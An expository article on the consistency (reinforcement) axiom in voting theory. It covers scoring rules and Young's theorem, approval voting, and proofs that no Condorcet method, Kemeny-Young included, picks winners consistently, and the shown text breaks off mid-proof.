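# The consistency axiom in voting theory and the special place of the Kemeny-Young rule

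## What does the consistency axiom require?

Voting theory, also known as social choice theory, studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Majority rule is widely accepted for choosing between two candidates. When there are three or more, dozens of rules are available, and they can elect different candidates from the same ballots. Theorists compare these rules by checking which axioms, or conditions that a good rule ought to meet, each one satisfies.

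The consistency axiom requires that if two separate groups of voters elect the same candidate under the same rule, counting all their ballots together should elect that candidate too. For example, if the northern and southern halves of a town both elect Ann, the town as a whole should elect Ann. Many well-known rules violate this axiom, including every rule that always elects a candidate who beats each rival head to head whenever there is one. The Kemeny-Young rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959 and whose properties H. Peyton Young later did much of the work on, ranks all the candidates instead of only choosing a winner. It satisfies the axiom when applied to the whole ranking, but not when applied only to the winner.

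### Ballots, profiles and margins

Each voter submits a ranked ballot, a strict ordering of all the candidates from best to worst. With three candidates a, b and c, there are six possible ballots, and the ballot abc ranks a first, b second and c last. A profile is the collection of all ballots from a group of voters. For example, 3abc + 2bca is the profile of five voters, three with the ballot abc and two with bca. Merging two groups with no voters in common adds their counts. If P is 3abc + 2bca and Q is abc + 4cab, then P + Q is 4abc + 2bca + 4cab.

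Nearly all the rules that theorists study treat voters alike (anonymity), so the result depends only on how many voters cast each ballot. They also treat candidates alike (neutrality), so if two candidates trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result.

The margin of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Suppose four voters rank the candidates abc, three rank them bca and two rank them cba. Five voters prefer b to a and four prefer a to b, so the margin of b over a is 1. Seven prefer b to c and two prefer c to b, so the margin of b over c is 5. Since b beats both rivals head to head, b is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who thought such a candidate should always win. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives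 the usual motivation, which is that if anyone else wins, a majority of voters prefer the same other candidate and could join forces to overthrow the result. Plurality, the rule that elects whoever has the most first-choice votes, elects a here with four votes, although a loses to both b and c head to head.

There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two candidates cannot both beat each other. There may also be none. The standard example has three voters:

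abc + bca + cab

Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majorities form a cycle, each with a margin of 1. Most of the difficulties in voting theory come from this majority cycle or larger ones.

Two facts about margins shorten later arguments. First, the margin of a over b in P + Q is the margin in P plus the margin in Q, so a candidate who beats every rival in both groups also beats every rival in the merged group. Second, the margins in a profile are either all odd or all even, because if k of n voters prefer a to b, the margin is k − (n − k) = 2k − n, which is odd exactly when n is. Brandt and colleagues cite a theorem of McGarvey, which Debord extended, that every pattern of all-odd or all-even margins comes from some profile. One can therefore specify margins without constructing the ballots.

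### The axiom

A voting rule f assigns to each profile P a nonempty set f(P), called the outcome. For a winner rule, the members of this set are candidates. If f(P) = {a}, then a wins outright, and if f(P) = {a, b}, then a and b tie.

A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must allow ties. In the profile abc + bca + cab, renaming a to b, b to c and c to a turns the three ballots into one another, so the profile does not change. A neutral and anonymous winner rule must then return a set that the renaming also leaves unchanged, and the only such set is {a, b, c}.

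The axiom in full: for any two groups with no voter in common and with profiles P and Q,

if f(P) ∩ f(Q) ≠ ∅, then f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q).

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap of two sets and ∅ for the empty set. If the two groups share at least one outcome, the outcomes of the merged group are exactly the shared ones.

Plurality shows why the axiom needs the word "exactly." Plurality counts only first-choice votes, so with three candidates, three totals are enough to describe a group of seven voters.

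| | a | b | c | Plurality winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 3 | 3 | 1 | a, b |
| Group two | 1 | 3 | 3 | b, c |
| Together | 4 | 6 | 4 | b |

Candidate b is the only winner the two groups have in common, and b alone wins the merged count. Candidate a ties with b in group one and is two votes behind in group two, so a finishes two votes behind in total. Candidate c ties with b in group two and is two votes behind in group one, so c also finishes two votes behind.

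Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, splits the axiom into two requirements for merging two voting districts. Whoever wins in both districts should win in the union. If there is such a candidate, nobody who loses to them in either district should tie with them in the union. The first requirement alone is the one-sided version of the axiom, under which f(P) ∩ f(Q) only has to be a subset of f(P + Q). In the plurality example, it would allow the merged group to elect b alone, a and b, b and c, or all three.

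The one-sided version is strictly weaker than the full axiom. A rule that makes every candidate with at least one first-choice vote a co-winner satisfies the one-sided version, because a candidate with a first-choice vote in each of two groups also has one in the merged group. But the rule fails the full axiom. If one group votes unanimously for a and another splits between a and b, the outcomes are {a} and {a, b}. Their overlap is {a}, but the merged outcome is {a, b}.

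For rules that always name a single winner, as in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025), the distinction disappears, because a candidate who wins in both groups is the only winner in their union. As the majority cycle shows, however, such a rule must favour some voter or candidate to break ties.

The axiom places no condition on the merged outcome when the groups have no winner in common. Suppose one district casts 5, 4 and 0 first-choice votes for a, b and c, and another casts 0, 4 and 5. Under plurality, which satisfies the axiom, a wins the first district and c the second, but b wins overall with eight votes to five each for a and c. A candidate can therefore win an election without winning any district. The axiom does rule out a candidate winning every district and losing overall.

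The axiom has two immediate consequences. First, if Q is a copy of P, with the same ballots cast by different voters, then an anonymous rule gives both groups the same outcome, so by the axiom it gives the combined group that outcome too. Repeating the argument extends this to any number of copies. Second, if Q ties completely, so that f(Q) contains every possible outcome, then f(P) ∩ f(Q) = f(P), and adding Q to P does not change the outcome. For example, under any neutral and anonymous winner rule that satisfies the axiom, the three ballots abc, bca and cab tie completely, so adding them to any three-candidate profile does not change who wins.

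### Winners and whole rankings

The formula also applies when the outcomes are rankings instead of candidates. A ranking rule returns one or more complete rankings, and several rankings again mean a tie. If one group's outcome is {abc, bac} and another's is {bac, bca}, the axiom requires the merged group to return only bac. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) extends the formula to groups that combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions.

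The same formula therefore gives two axioms, consistency for winners and consistency for rankings. They are easy to confuse because every ranking rule also yields a winner rule, which selects the candidates who stand first in at least one of the returned rankings. However, *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) points out that a rule can be consistent for rankings but not for winners, and vice versa.

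In the case that matters most for Kemeny-Young, two committees agree that a comes first but disagree about the order of b and c, so one returns abc and the other acb. Consistency for rankings places no condition on the merged committee here, because the two committees have no ranking in common. It would even allow the merged committee to put b first. Consistency for winners does apply, because both committees put a first, and it requires the merged committee to do the same. Consistency for rankings applies less often because its precondition is more demanding.

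Conversely, a rule can satisfy the axiom for first places but not for rankings. One contrived example puts the plurality winner first and orders the remaining candidates by their first-choice votes, from most to least if the number of voters is odd and from least to most if it is even. Its first places satisfy the axiom because they are those of plurality. But if two groups of seven voters each give a, b and c 4, 2 and 1 first-choice votes, the rule returns abc for each group and acb for the combined fourteen voters. Young and Levenglick conclude that consistency for rankings seems the less stringent requirement but is not, strictly speaking, a weaker one.

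A ranking rule also need not treat the majority cycle as a complete tie. Symmetry forced a winner rule to return the full tie {a, b, c}. For rankings, renaming the candidates in a circle turns abc into bca and bca into cab, and turns acb into bac and bac into cba, but never takes a ranking from one trio to the other. A neutral and anonymous ranking rule may therefore return all six rankings, or only abc, bca and cab, or only acb, bac and cba. In the last two cases, adding the cycle to another profile can change the result without violating the axiom.

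### Names and origins

The axiom goes back to Smith's *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973). Earlier work had mostly assumed a fixed set of voters. Smith asked for a procedure that works for any number of voters, which makes it possible to compare the results for two groups with the result for both combined. The rules in that paper return a single collective ranking, possibly with ties, and the condition applies to each pair of candidates: if two groups each prefer A to B, the combined group should too. Smith called this "separability". Young took up the idea in two papers in 1974 and another in 1975. One of the 1974 papers considers only single collective rankings, according to the survey *The axiomatic characterization of majority voting and scoring rules*, and the 1975 paper deals with sets of winners. Young and Levenglick introduced the version for sets of rankings.

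Myerson traces the later name "reinforcement" to Young and to Hervé Moulin, both writing in 1988. It is probably the more common term today. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 1997), a survey of more than forty results, uses it for all three forms. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) reserves it for sets of rankings and calls the condition on first places "reinforcement at the top".

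Some papers use "consistency" and "reinforcement" for two different axioms on rankings. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) uses "consistency" for Smith's pair-by-pair condition, which asks for more than agreement on whole rankings. If two groups return abc and acb, they agree that a is above b and that a is above c, so under Smith's condition the merged group must keep a above both. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer, 2024) compares the two conditions. The difference between them reconciles two results that seem to contradict each other. Among rules that meet some mild conditions, only scoring rules (those that award points for positions on the ballot) satisfy Smith's condition when the outcome is a collective ranking. Kemeny-Young is not a scoring rule, but it satisfies reinforcement for rankings, which concerns sets of complete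 rankings.

Writers on electoral reform also call the axiom "join-consistency", and they call a violation of it for winners the "multiple-districts paradox". Brandt and colleagues call the same violation the "reinforcement paradox".

The word "consistent" has two other meanings that don't concern merging groups. Much of the literature calls a rule "Condorcet-consistent" if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. "Condorcet method" is the safer name, because no such rule satisfies the consistency axiom for winners when there are three or more candidates. In statistics, an estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as the amount of data grows. A voting rule can have this property whether or not it satisfies the consistency axiom.

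## Which rules for picking a winner are consistent?

Plurality satisfies the axiom because each candidate's total in the merged group is the sum of their totals in the two separate groups. The same reasoning applies to all scoring rules. Young proved in 1975 that these are the only consistent rules that meet three further conditions.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and elects the candidate with the most points. A score vector (s₁, s₂, ..., sₘ) lists the points for each position, from first to last among m candidates. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on, down to zero for last. Anti-plurality gives one point for every place except the last, so it elects the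 candidate whom the fewest voters rank last.

These rules can disagree completely. Suppose ten voters cast the ballots 2abc + 3acb + 4bca + cba.

| Rule | Score vector | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 | a |
| Borda | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 11 | 9 | b |
| Anti-plurality | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 7 | 8 | c |

Only the relative spacing of the scores matters. The vector (5, 3, 1) gives the same winners as (2, 1, 0), because it doubles every score and adds one.

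All scoring rules are consistent, and the proof is short. Write S(x, P) for candidate x's total in profile P. Every ballot in the merged profile comes from exactly one of the two groups, so

S(x, P + Q) = S(x, P) + S(x, Q).

Suppose x wins in both groups, and let y be any rival. Then x has at least as many points as y in each group, and therefore also in the merged group, so x still wins. If y lost in either group, x has strictly more points than y there, and therefore also in the merged group, so y loses. So the winners in the merged group are exactly the candidates who won in both groups.

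The argument still works if a second scoring rule breaks ties. For example, a rule might elect the plurality winner and break ties by the number of second places. Each candidate then has a pair of totals, and the rule compares the second totals only when the first are equal. Pairs add across groups just as single totals do, and adding them preserves this order. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, calls such rules composite.

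### Young's theorem

Young proved in 1975 that an anonymous, neutral and continuous winner rule is consistent if and only if it is a scoring rule. If continuity is not required, the anonymous, neutral and consistent rules are exactly the scoring rules and the composite rules.

Continuity means that enough copies of one group's ballots outweigh any fixed second group, which can at most break ties. In symbols, for any profiles P and Q, the winners in nP + Q are all winners in P once n is large enough. The rule that breaks plurality ties by second places, which Merlin uses as an example, violates this. On the profile abc + bca, a and b have one first place each, but b also has a second place, so b wins. A million copies of this profile also elect b, but if we add a single abc ballot, a wins by 1,000,001 first places to 1,000,000. The same happens with any number of copies.

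Dropping any of the other conditions allows different rules. Without neutrality, the scores can depend on the candidate. A rule that counts each first-choice vote for the incumbent twice is still anonymous, continuous and consistent. Without anonymity, the rule can single out a voter, for example by always electing the oldest voter's favourite. This rule is consistent because if two groups both elect a, the oldest person in the merged group was the oldest in one of them and so favours a. Without consistency, many more rules are possible. One is minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head margin is the best. It is anonymous, neutral and continuous, but it is not a scoring rule, so by Young's theorem it must violate consistency for some pair of groups.

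The theorem does not require scores to fall from the top of the ballot to the bottom, so it allows some strange rules. The vector (0, 0, 1), which elects whoever has the most last places, satisfies every condition, and so does (0, 0, 0), under which everybody always ties. Skowron and colleagues point out that one has to add a form of the Pareto principle, which requires the result to respect unanimous preferences, to get scoring rules in the usual sense.

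### Where the scores come from

The proof uses geometry to show why a condition about merging groups leads to scores for positions. With three candidates, an anonymous rule needs only the counts of the six possible ballots, so a profile can be treated as a point in six dimensions.

Profiles with whole numbers of voters fill only part of that space, but the rule extends to the rest. Copying a profile does not change its outcome, so a profile with fractional counts can take the outcome of a whole-number profile with the same proportions. Adding one ballot of each of the six kinds does not change the outcome either, because those six ballots form a complete tie. A profile with negative counts can therefore take the outcome of the profile we get by adding enough of these sets to make every count positive.

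Suppose that a wins in both P and Q. By consistency, a also wins in P + Q, and so at the midpoint between P and Q, which has the same proportions. Other weighted averages work the same way, so the set of profiles where a wins is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set where b wins is also convex. If the two sets meet only along their edges, a flat surface separates them. The equation of this surface has one coefficient for each type of ballot, which measures how strongly that ballot favours a over b.

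The remaining step is to show that these coefficients depend only on the positions of a and b. Merlin sets out Young's argument for rules that return a collective ranking, where a and b can be compared regardless of c. The argument uses, for each position, the number of ballots with a there minus the number with b there. In the ten-voter profile above, a has five first places, no second places and five last places, while b has four, three and three, so the differences are (1, −3, 2). The differences always sum to zero because a and b each appear once on every ballot.

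If all the differences are zero, a and b must tie. With three candidates, every such profile is a combination of four building blocks:

- abc + bca + cab
- acb + bac + cba
- cab + cba
- acb + bca

For each block, some renaming of the candidates turns a into b and leaves the block unchanged. Swapping a and b works for the last two blocks, and rotating the names in a circle works for the other two. By neutrality, a and b tie in every block, and by consistency they tie in every combination of blocks.

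So only the differences matter. If two profiles have the same differences, one equals the other plus a profile in which a and b tie, and adding a tie does not change which of them is ahead. The six dimensions therefore reduce to the plane of triples that sum to zero. The regions where a is ahead and where b is ahead are both convex, and they are mirror images because swapping the names reverses every sign. Unless the rule always ties, the two regions fill the plane apart from their shared boundary. If ties filled a patch of the plane, one could move a tiny distance from a point inside the patch towards a profile where a is ahead. Consistency would put a ahead at the new point, but that point would still be inside the patch, where a and b tie.

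The boundary between the regions is a straight line through the origin, with an equation of the form

s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃ = 0,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences. Candidate a is ahead when the left-hand side is positive, which is the same as a having more points than b when the positions are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃. The coefficients of the line are the scores, and by neutrality they are the same for every pair of candidates. At (1, −3, 2), the plurality vector gives 1, so a is ahead of b, while the Borda vector gives 2 − 3 = −1, so b is ahead.

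A continuous rule must declare a tie on the line itself. A consistent rule that is not continuous may divide the line again, and the same argument then produces a second score vector, which breaks ties. With m candidates, the rule can make at most m − 1 such divisions in all. Smith had published a similar theorem for collective rankings in 1973, and Merlin credits Young with a shorter and clearer proof.

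### Singling out Borda and plurality

Once consistency has narrowed the choice to scoring rules, one or two more conditions are often enough to pick out a single rule. Young did this for Borda in 1974, a year before the general theorem, by proving that it is the only winner rule that is neutral, consistent and faithful and has the cancellation property. A rule is faithful if, when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice is the sole winner. Cancellation requires all the candidates to tie whenever every head-to-head comparison is a tie. The 1974 theorem does not assume anonymity or continuity.

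For three candidates, the general theorem shows why cancellation leads to Borda. In the profile abc + cba, every margin is zero, so cancellation requires all three candidates to tie. Under a scoring rule, a and c each get s₁ + s₃ and b gets 2s₂. These are equal only if s₂ is exactly halfway between s₁ and s₃. Faithfulness then requires s₁ to be the largest, which gives the Borda vector or an equivalent one. Any tie-breaking scores must satisfy the same equation, so they break no ties that Borda leaves. Plurality fails cancellation on this profile because it elects only a and c, and anti-plurality fails because it elects only b.

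Borda has the cancellation property because a candidate's Borda score is the number of rivals ranked below that candidate, summed over all the ballots, so the scores can be computed from the head-to-head counts alone. No scoring rule elects the Condorcet winner every time. But Smith, and later Fishburn and Gehrlein, showed that among scoring rules with a single score vector, only Borda never elects a candidate who loses to every rival head to head.

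According to a theorem of Richelson that Ching later sharpened, plurality is the only anonymous, neutral and consistent winner rule whose outcome never changes when one removes a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. Borda violates this last condition. On the ballots 3abc + 2bca, b wins with seven points to six for a and two for c. Every voter prefers b to c, but if c withdraws, a beats b by three votes to two.

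In the same example, Borda elects b even though three of the five voters put a first. Lepelley showed in 1992 that plurality is the only scoring rule that always elects a candidate whom more than half the voters put first. Barberà and Dutta characterised anti-plurality in 1982 using consistency, anonymity, neutrality and two conditions on how changes to a voter's ranking may affect a winner. One of these conditions is that a voter cannot make a winner lose by reordering only the candidates above that winner.

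### Approval voting and other ballots

Young's theorem concerns ranked ballots, but consistency can be defined for any kind of ballot. In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A candidate's total is the sum of their approvals in each group, so the rule is consistent.

Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that approval voting is the only rule for approval ballots that satisfies a few simple axioms, which Chebotarev and Shamis list as neutrality, reinforcement and disjoint equality. Disjoint equality means that if there are two voters and they approve no candidate in common, every candidate that either of them approves wins. *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (Brandl and Peters, 2022) gives eight characterisations of the rule, all of which use consistency. Its base theorem replaces neutrality with faithfulness,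 which here means that when there is only one voter, the winners are exactly the candidates that voter approves.

Peters (2021), in *Approval Voting*, a set of lecture slides, gives a proof of the base theorem that needs no geometry. Take any profile and any rule with the three properties. Let b be a candidate with the most approvals and c any candidate the rule elects. Then add new voters as follows:

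- for each ballot that approves b but not c, add a voter who approves only c;
- for each ballot that approves c but not b, add a voter who approves only b;
- for each ballot that approves neither, add a voter who approves just b and c.

Each original ballot shares no candidate with its new partner, so by disjoint equality the pair elects both b and c, perhaps along with others. A ballot that approves both needs no partner, because by faithfulness it elects both on its own. By consistency, the enlarged electorate elects both b and c.

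Now consider the new voters on their own. Since b has at least as many approvals as c, there are at least as many new ballots for c alone as for b alone. Match them up, one against one. Each matched pair elects b and c, and so does each new ballot for both. If some ballots for c alone are left over, the new voters elect only c. Otherwise they elect b and c. Either way, c wins among both the original voters and the new ones, so by consistency the winners in the enlarged electorate are exactly those that the two groups share. Since b is one of them, b must have won in each group. The rule therefore elects b in the original profile, as approval voting does. And since b also won among the new voters, no ballots for c alone were left over, so c has as many approvals as b. The rule thus elects every candidate with the most approvals and nobody else. (If there are no new voters, every ballot approves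 both b and c, and the result is immediate.)

Fishburn's theorem resembles Young's theorem about Borda because both follow from one result in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2024). The result uses a net score for each candidate. For every rival, take the number of voters who find the candidate at least as good as the rival, subtract the number who find the rival at least as good as the candidate, and add up these differences. On ranked ballots, the candidates with the highest net score are the Borda winners. On approval ballots with m candidates, a voter who approves k of them adds m − k to the score of each approved candidate and subtracts k from each of the others. The difference between the two is always m, so the candidates with the most approvals have the highest net score. The shared result is that, across a wide range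 of ballot types, only three rules satisfy neutrality, consistency and cancellation: the one that elects the highest net score, the one that elects the lowest, and the one that always declares a complete tie.

Other consistent rules for approval ballots give less weight to voters who approve many candidates. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) restates a characterisation of these "size approval" rules by reinforcement, continuity, anonymity, neutrality and two conditions on how ballots count. If one of those two conditions is strengthened, continuity becomes unnecessary and only ordinary approval voting satisfies the axioms. A basic example in Endriss's *Approval-Based Scoring Rules* (2025) is even-and-equal cumulative voting, a size approval rule in which each voter splits one vote evenly among the candidates they approve. Myerson generalised furthest by leaving the form of the ballot open.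 With a weakened form of neutrality, the other axioms still imply that every ballot assigns points to candidates and the highest total wins.

The theory also covers committee elections. Skowron and colleagues prove a version of the Smith and Young theorems in which voters rank individual candidates and the rule gives points to a committee according to its members' positions in each ranking. For approval ballots, *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) uses consistency to characterise a class called counting rules. Under one of these, each voter gives a committee one point for every member they approve, and under another, each voter gives it a single point if they approve at least one member. Both rules add up points across voters, but they favour very different committees.

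### Medians and eliminations

A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* doubts the premise that voters simply divide candidates into two classes. The reviewer takes up Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's argument that approval might mean "at least acceptable" to one electorate and "at least good" to another, and that the winner can depend on which meaning voters use. Balinski and Laraki proposed majority judgment instead, in which voters give every candidate a grade and the highest median grade wins (Felsenthal 2010, *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*).

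Majority judgment is not consistent. Two groups of three voters are enough to show this, with the grades poor, acceptable, good and very good.

| | Grades for a | Grades for b | Median of a | Median of b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 3 acceptable | 2 poor, 1 good | acceptable | poor | a |
| Group two | 1 acceptable, 2 very good | 3 good | very good | good | a |
| Together | 4 acceptable, 2 very good | 2 poor, 4 good | acceptable | good | b |

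The merged group's median can't be worked out from the medians of the two groups. The single "good" for b in group one and the "acceptable" for a in group two don't affect the medians of their own groups, but both affect the medians of the merged group. Range voting, which elects the candidate with the highest average grade, avoids this problem when every voter grades every candidate, because the highest average is then also the highest total, and totals add when groups merge. If the four grades are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, a wins group one by 3 to 2, group two by 7 to 6, and the merged group by 10 to 8.

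Elimination causes trouble even when each round is a simple count. Under instant-runoff voting, which Australia uses to elect its House of Representatives, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and those ballots pass to the next candidate on them. This repeats until someone has a majority. Consider two districts of thirteen voters each:

- District one: 4abc + 3bac + 6cab
- District two: 4abc + 6bac + 3cab

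| | First choices for a, b, c | Eliminated | Final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District one | 4, 3, 6 | b | a 7, c 6 | a |
| District two | 4, 6, 3 | c | a 7, b 6 | a |
| Together | 8, 9, 9 | a | b 17, c 9 | b |

Candidate a wins each district because a rival drops out and all of that rival's ballots transfer to a. The rival is b in district one and c in district two. When the districts merge, each rival's strength in one district makes up for its weakness in the other. Both now have nine first choices to a's eight, so a drops out before receiving any transfers. In the geometric terms of Young's proof, the set of profiles where a wins is not convex, since the midpoint between two of its members elects b. A two-round election, in which the top two candidates go to a runoff whenever nobody has a majority, also violates consistency on these ballots.

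Candidate a beats each rival head to head in each district, and by 17 to 9 in the merged group, so any Condorcet method would elect a all three times. Two such methods also work by elimination, but use Borda scores instead of first choices. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, and Nanson's repeatedly removes every candidate whose score is not above the average. Goto and Nakada (2026) characterise both with axioms close to the ones Young used for Borda, though neither rule can satisfy consistency for winners, because no Condorcet method can.

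## Why can no Condorcet method pick winners consistently?

Margins add when two groups of voters merge, so a candidate who is the Condorcet winner in both groups is also the Condorcet winner of the merged group. A Condorcet method elects that candidate all three times, as the axiom requires. If the groups have different Condorcet winners, they share no outcome and the axiom does not apply. So a Condorcet method can violate consistency only when at least one group has no Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick showed in a 1977 report, published in a journal in 1978, that with three or more candidates every Condorcet method violates consistency for winners, however it chooses in such cases.

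### The original argument

Young and Levenglick's theorem concerns weak Condorcet winners, who lose to no rival head to head but may tie with some. A profile can have several of them. The theorem covers rules that elect exactly the set of weak Condorcet winners whenever any exist. This condition is stricter than electing the ordinary Condorcet winner, so the theorem as stated excludes fewer rules than one about all Condorcet methods would.

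The proof, credited to Bengt Hansson, starts from any profile of n voters with no weak Condorcet winner. Suppose the rule elects a, perhaps along with others. Since a is not a weak Condorcet winner, some rival b beats a by a margin k. Add a second group of 2n + k voters who all put a and b in the top two places and agree on the order of everyone else. Of these, n + k rank a above b and n rank b above a. Then a beats b by k in the second group and beats everyone else unanimously, so a wins there alone. By consistency, a must also win alone in the merged group. But a and b tie in the merged group, and both beat every other candidate because the second group has more than twice as many voters as the first. Both are therefore weak Condorcet winners, so the rule must elect both, which is a contradiction.

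This version depends on how the rule treats a tie between a and b, but Young and Levenglick's second version does not. It starts with two copies of P, which have the same winners as P. The margin of b over a is 2k in the doubled group and −k in the added one, so b beats a by k overall and is the ordinary Condorcet winner. The rule must elect b alone, although a won in both groups. If P is the three-voter majority cycle, n is 3 and k is 1, so the two groups have six and seven voters. For decades this thirteen-voter example was the smallest known.

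Young and Levenglick also remark that a rule of their kind is consistent as long as every profile involved has a weak Condorcet winner. This holds for the one-sided axiom but not the full one. The ballots acb and cba make a and c weak Condorcet winners, and the ballots abc and bca make a and b weak Condorcet winners. The full axiom requires a alone to win when the four ballots are combined, but every pairwise margin is then zero, so all three candidates are weak Condorcet winners. Four voters are therefore enough for a contradiction under Young and Levenglick's definition. The question is harder for rules that only have to elect an ordinary Condorcet winner.

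### Nine voters

A short proof for these rules needs nine voters. Brandt and colleagues credit it to Keyvan Kardel. The first group has six voters, two for each ballot in the majority cycle:

2abc + 2bca + 2cab

Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by four votes to two. There is no Condorcet winner, but the rule must elect someone. Suppose a is among the winners. Now bring in a second group of three voters:

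2acb + cab

In this group a beats c by two votes to one and b by three to none, so a is the Condorcet winner and wins alone. Since a wins in both groups, consistency requires a to be among the winners when all nine vote together. But in the merged group c beats a by five votes to four (two bca voters and three cab voters) and beats b by the same margin (three cab voters and two acb voters). So c is the Condorcet winner, and the rule must elect c alone.

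It does not matter that the proof began with a. If the rule elects b or c from the cycle instead, a different second group leads to the same contradiction:

| Winner from the six voters | Second group | Condorcet winner of the second group | Condorcet winner of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2acb + cab | a | c |
| b | 2bac + abc | b | a |
| c | 2cba + bca | c | b |

Each row comes from the one above by renaming a to b, b to c and c to a, which leaves the six ballots of the first group unchanged. The renaming only saves writing out three similar arguments. The proof does not assume that the rule is neutral, so it also covers a rule that always breaks cycles in favour of a. It does not assume anonymity either, because no voters exchange ballots.

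The proof also needs only the one-sided axiom. Brandt and colleagues point out that the other half, which allows only shared winners to win in the merged group, leads to the same contradiction, because a is the only shared winner here. A Condorcet method therefore cannot satisfy either half. They also note that the proof applies the axiom in a case where it is especially hard to reject. Candidate a is already winning, and the new voters have a as their Condorcet winner, yet a loses once they join.

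With more than three candidates, one can add the others at the bottom of every ballot in the same order. The proof must then show that none of these extra candidates can win among the first six voters. Brandt (2025) shows this in the lecture slides *Voting Among Three Candidates* by adding another three voters. If an extra candidate x did win among the six, the new voters would all rank x first, followed by a, b, c and the rest. They elect x, so by consistency x should also win among all nine. But a beats x by six votes to three, c by five to four, and everyone else by more, so a Condorcet method must elect a alone.

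### Five voters, if the rule treats everyone alike

If the rule is anonymous and neutral, five voters are enough. The proof by Brandt and colleagues uses three small groups:

- P: cab
- Q: abc + bac
- R: abc + bca + cab

The single voter in P makes c the Condorcet winner. In P + Q, a beats both b and c by two votes to one, so the rule must elect a alone. If c also won in Q, consistency would require c to win in P + Q, so c does not win in Q. Swapping the names a and b leaves the ballots in Q unchanged, so an anonymous and neutral rule elects both or neither. Since somebody must win, it elects both.

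R is the majority cycle, where symmetry forces all three candidates to tie. Therefore b wins in both Q and R and must be among the winners in Q + R. But Q + R is

2abc + bac + bca + cab

and here a beats b by three votes to two and c by three votes to two. The rule must elect a alone, which is a contradiction. The one-sided axiom is again enough.

Symmetry reduces the number of voters needed because it fixes the outcome in Q and R. In the nine-voter proof, the rule could elect any candidate in the cycle, so the second group needed a strict majority for that winner, and overturning that majority took two copies of the cycle. Here, one copy is enough to turn the tie between a and b into a victory for a.

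### Eight voters and the SAT solver

In a June 2022 lecture, Hervé Moulin asked for the smallest number of voters at which the theorem holds. Brandt and colleagues found that the answer for three candidates is eight, if the rule need not be anonymous or neutral. They used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

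With a fixed number of voters and candidates there are finitely many profiles, so a voting rule can be written as a table with one row for each profile. The formula has a variable for each pair of a profile and a candidate, which is true if that candidate wins in that profile. The axioms become clauses, which are conditions that must all hold at once. For each profile, one clause requires that at least one candidate wins. Other clauses require that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only winner.

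Consistency needs an additional variable for each pair of groups, which is true if the two groups share a winner. Brandt and colleagues then add three kinds of clause for each candidate x:

- if x wins in both groups, the groups share a winner;
- if the groups share a winner and x wins in the merged group, x wins in each of the two groups;
- if the groups share a winner and x wins in both, x wins in the merged group.

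If the solver finds an assignment that satisfies every clause, the assignment is a voting rule with the required properties, written out as a table. If it finds that there is none, no such rule exists. In that case one can look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. A small subset can be read as an ordinary proof. In the nine-voter argument, for example, one clause requires that a, b or c wins from the six voters, and a few more clauses rule out each in turn.

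Solving such formulas is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all of them. But *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (2017), which uses the same technique, notes that modern solvers often handle even large ones quickly. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters studied whether voters can gain by staying at home. Their formula had 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses, and their solver took 50 minutes.

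With three candidates, each of eight voters can cast one of six ballots or abstain, which gives 7⁸ profiles, more than five million. Consistency adds conditions on pairs of profiles. Brandt and colleagues needed only some of the profiles, because if no rule can meet the conditions on a subset, no rule can meet them on all of them. They kept only the profiles from an eight-voter proof for anonymous rules, together with every version of those profiles that comes from exchanging voters or candidates. The solver found that the clauses contradict one another. There is still no proof that a person could reasonably read, because the smallest contradictory sets of clauses they extracted involve hundreds or even thousands of profiles.

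The eight-voter proof for anonymous rules is short, however. Let C be the majority cycle abc + bca + cab, and suppose again that a is among its winners. Consider two groups of four:

- P: abc + acb + 2cab
- Q: 2acb + bca + cab

First, a does not win in P. In C + P, c beats both a and b by four votes to three, so c wins alone, whereas a would have to win there after winning in both C and P. The margins of c are the same in C + Q, so a does not win in Q either. Second, b does not win in P or Q. A single bac voter elects b, but when that voter joins either group, a beats both rivals and wins alone. That leaves c as the only winner in both P and Q, so by the full axiom c is the only winner in P + Q, which is

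abc + 3acb + bca + 3cab.

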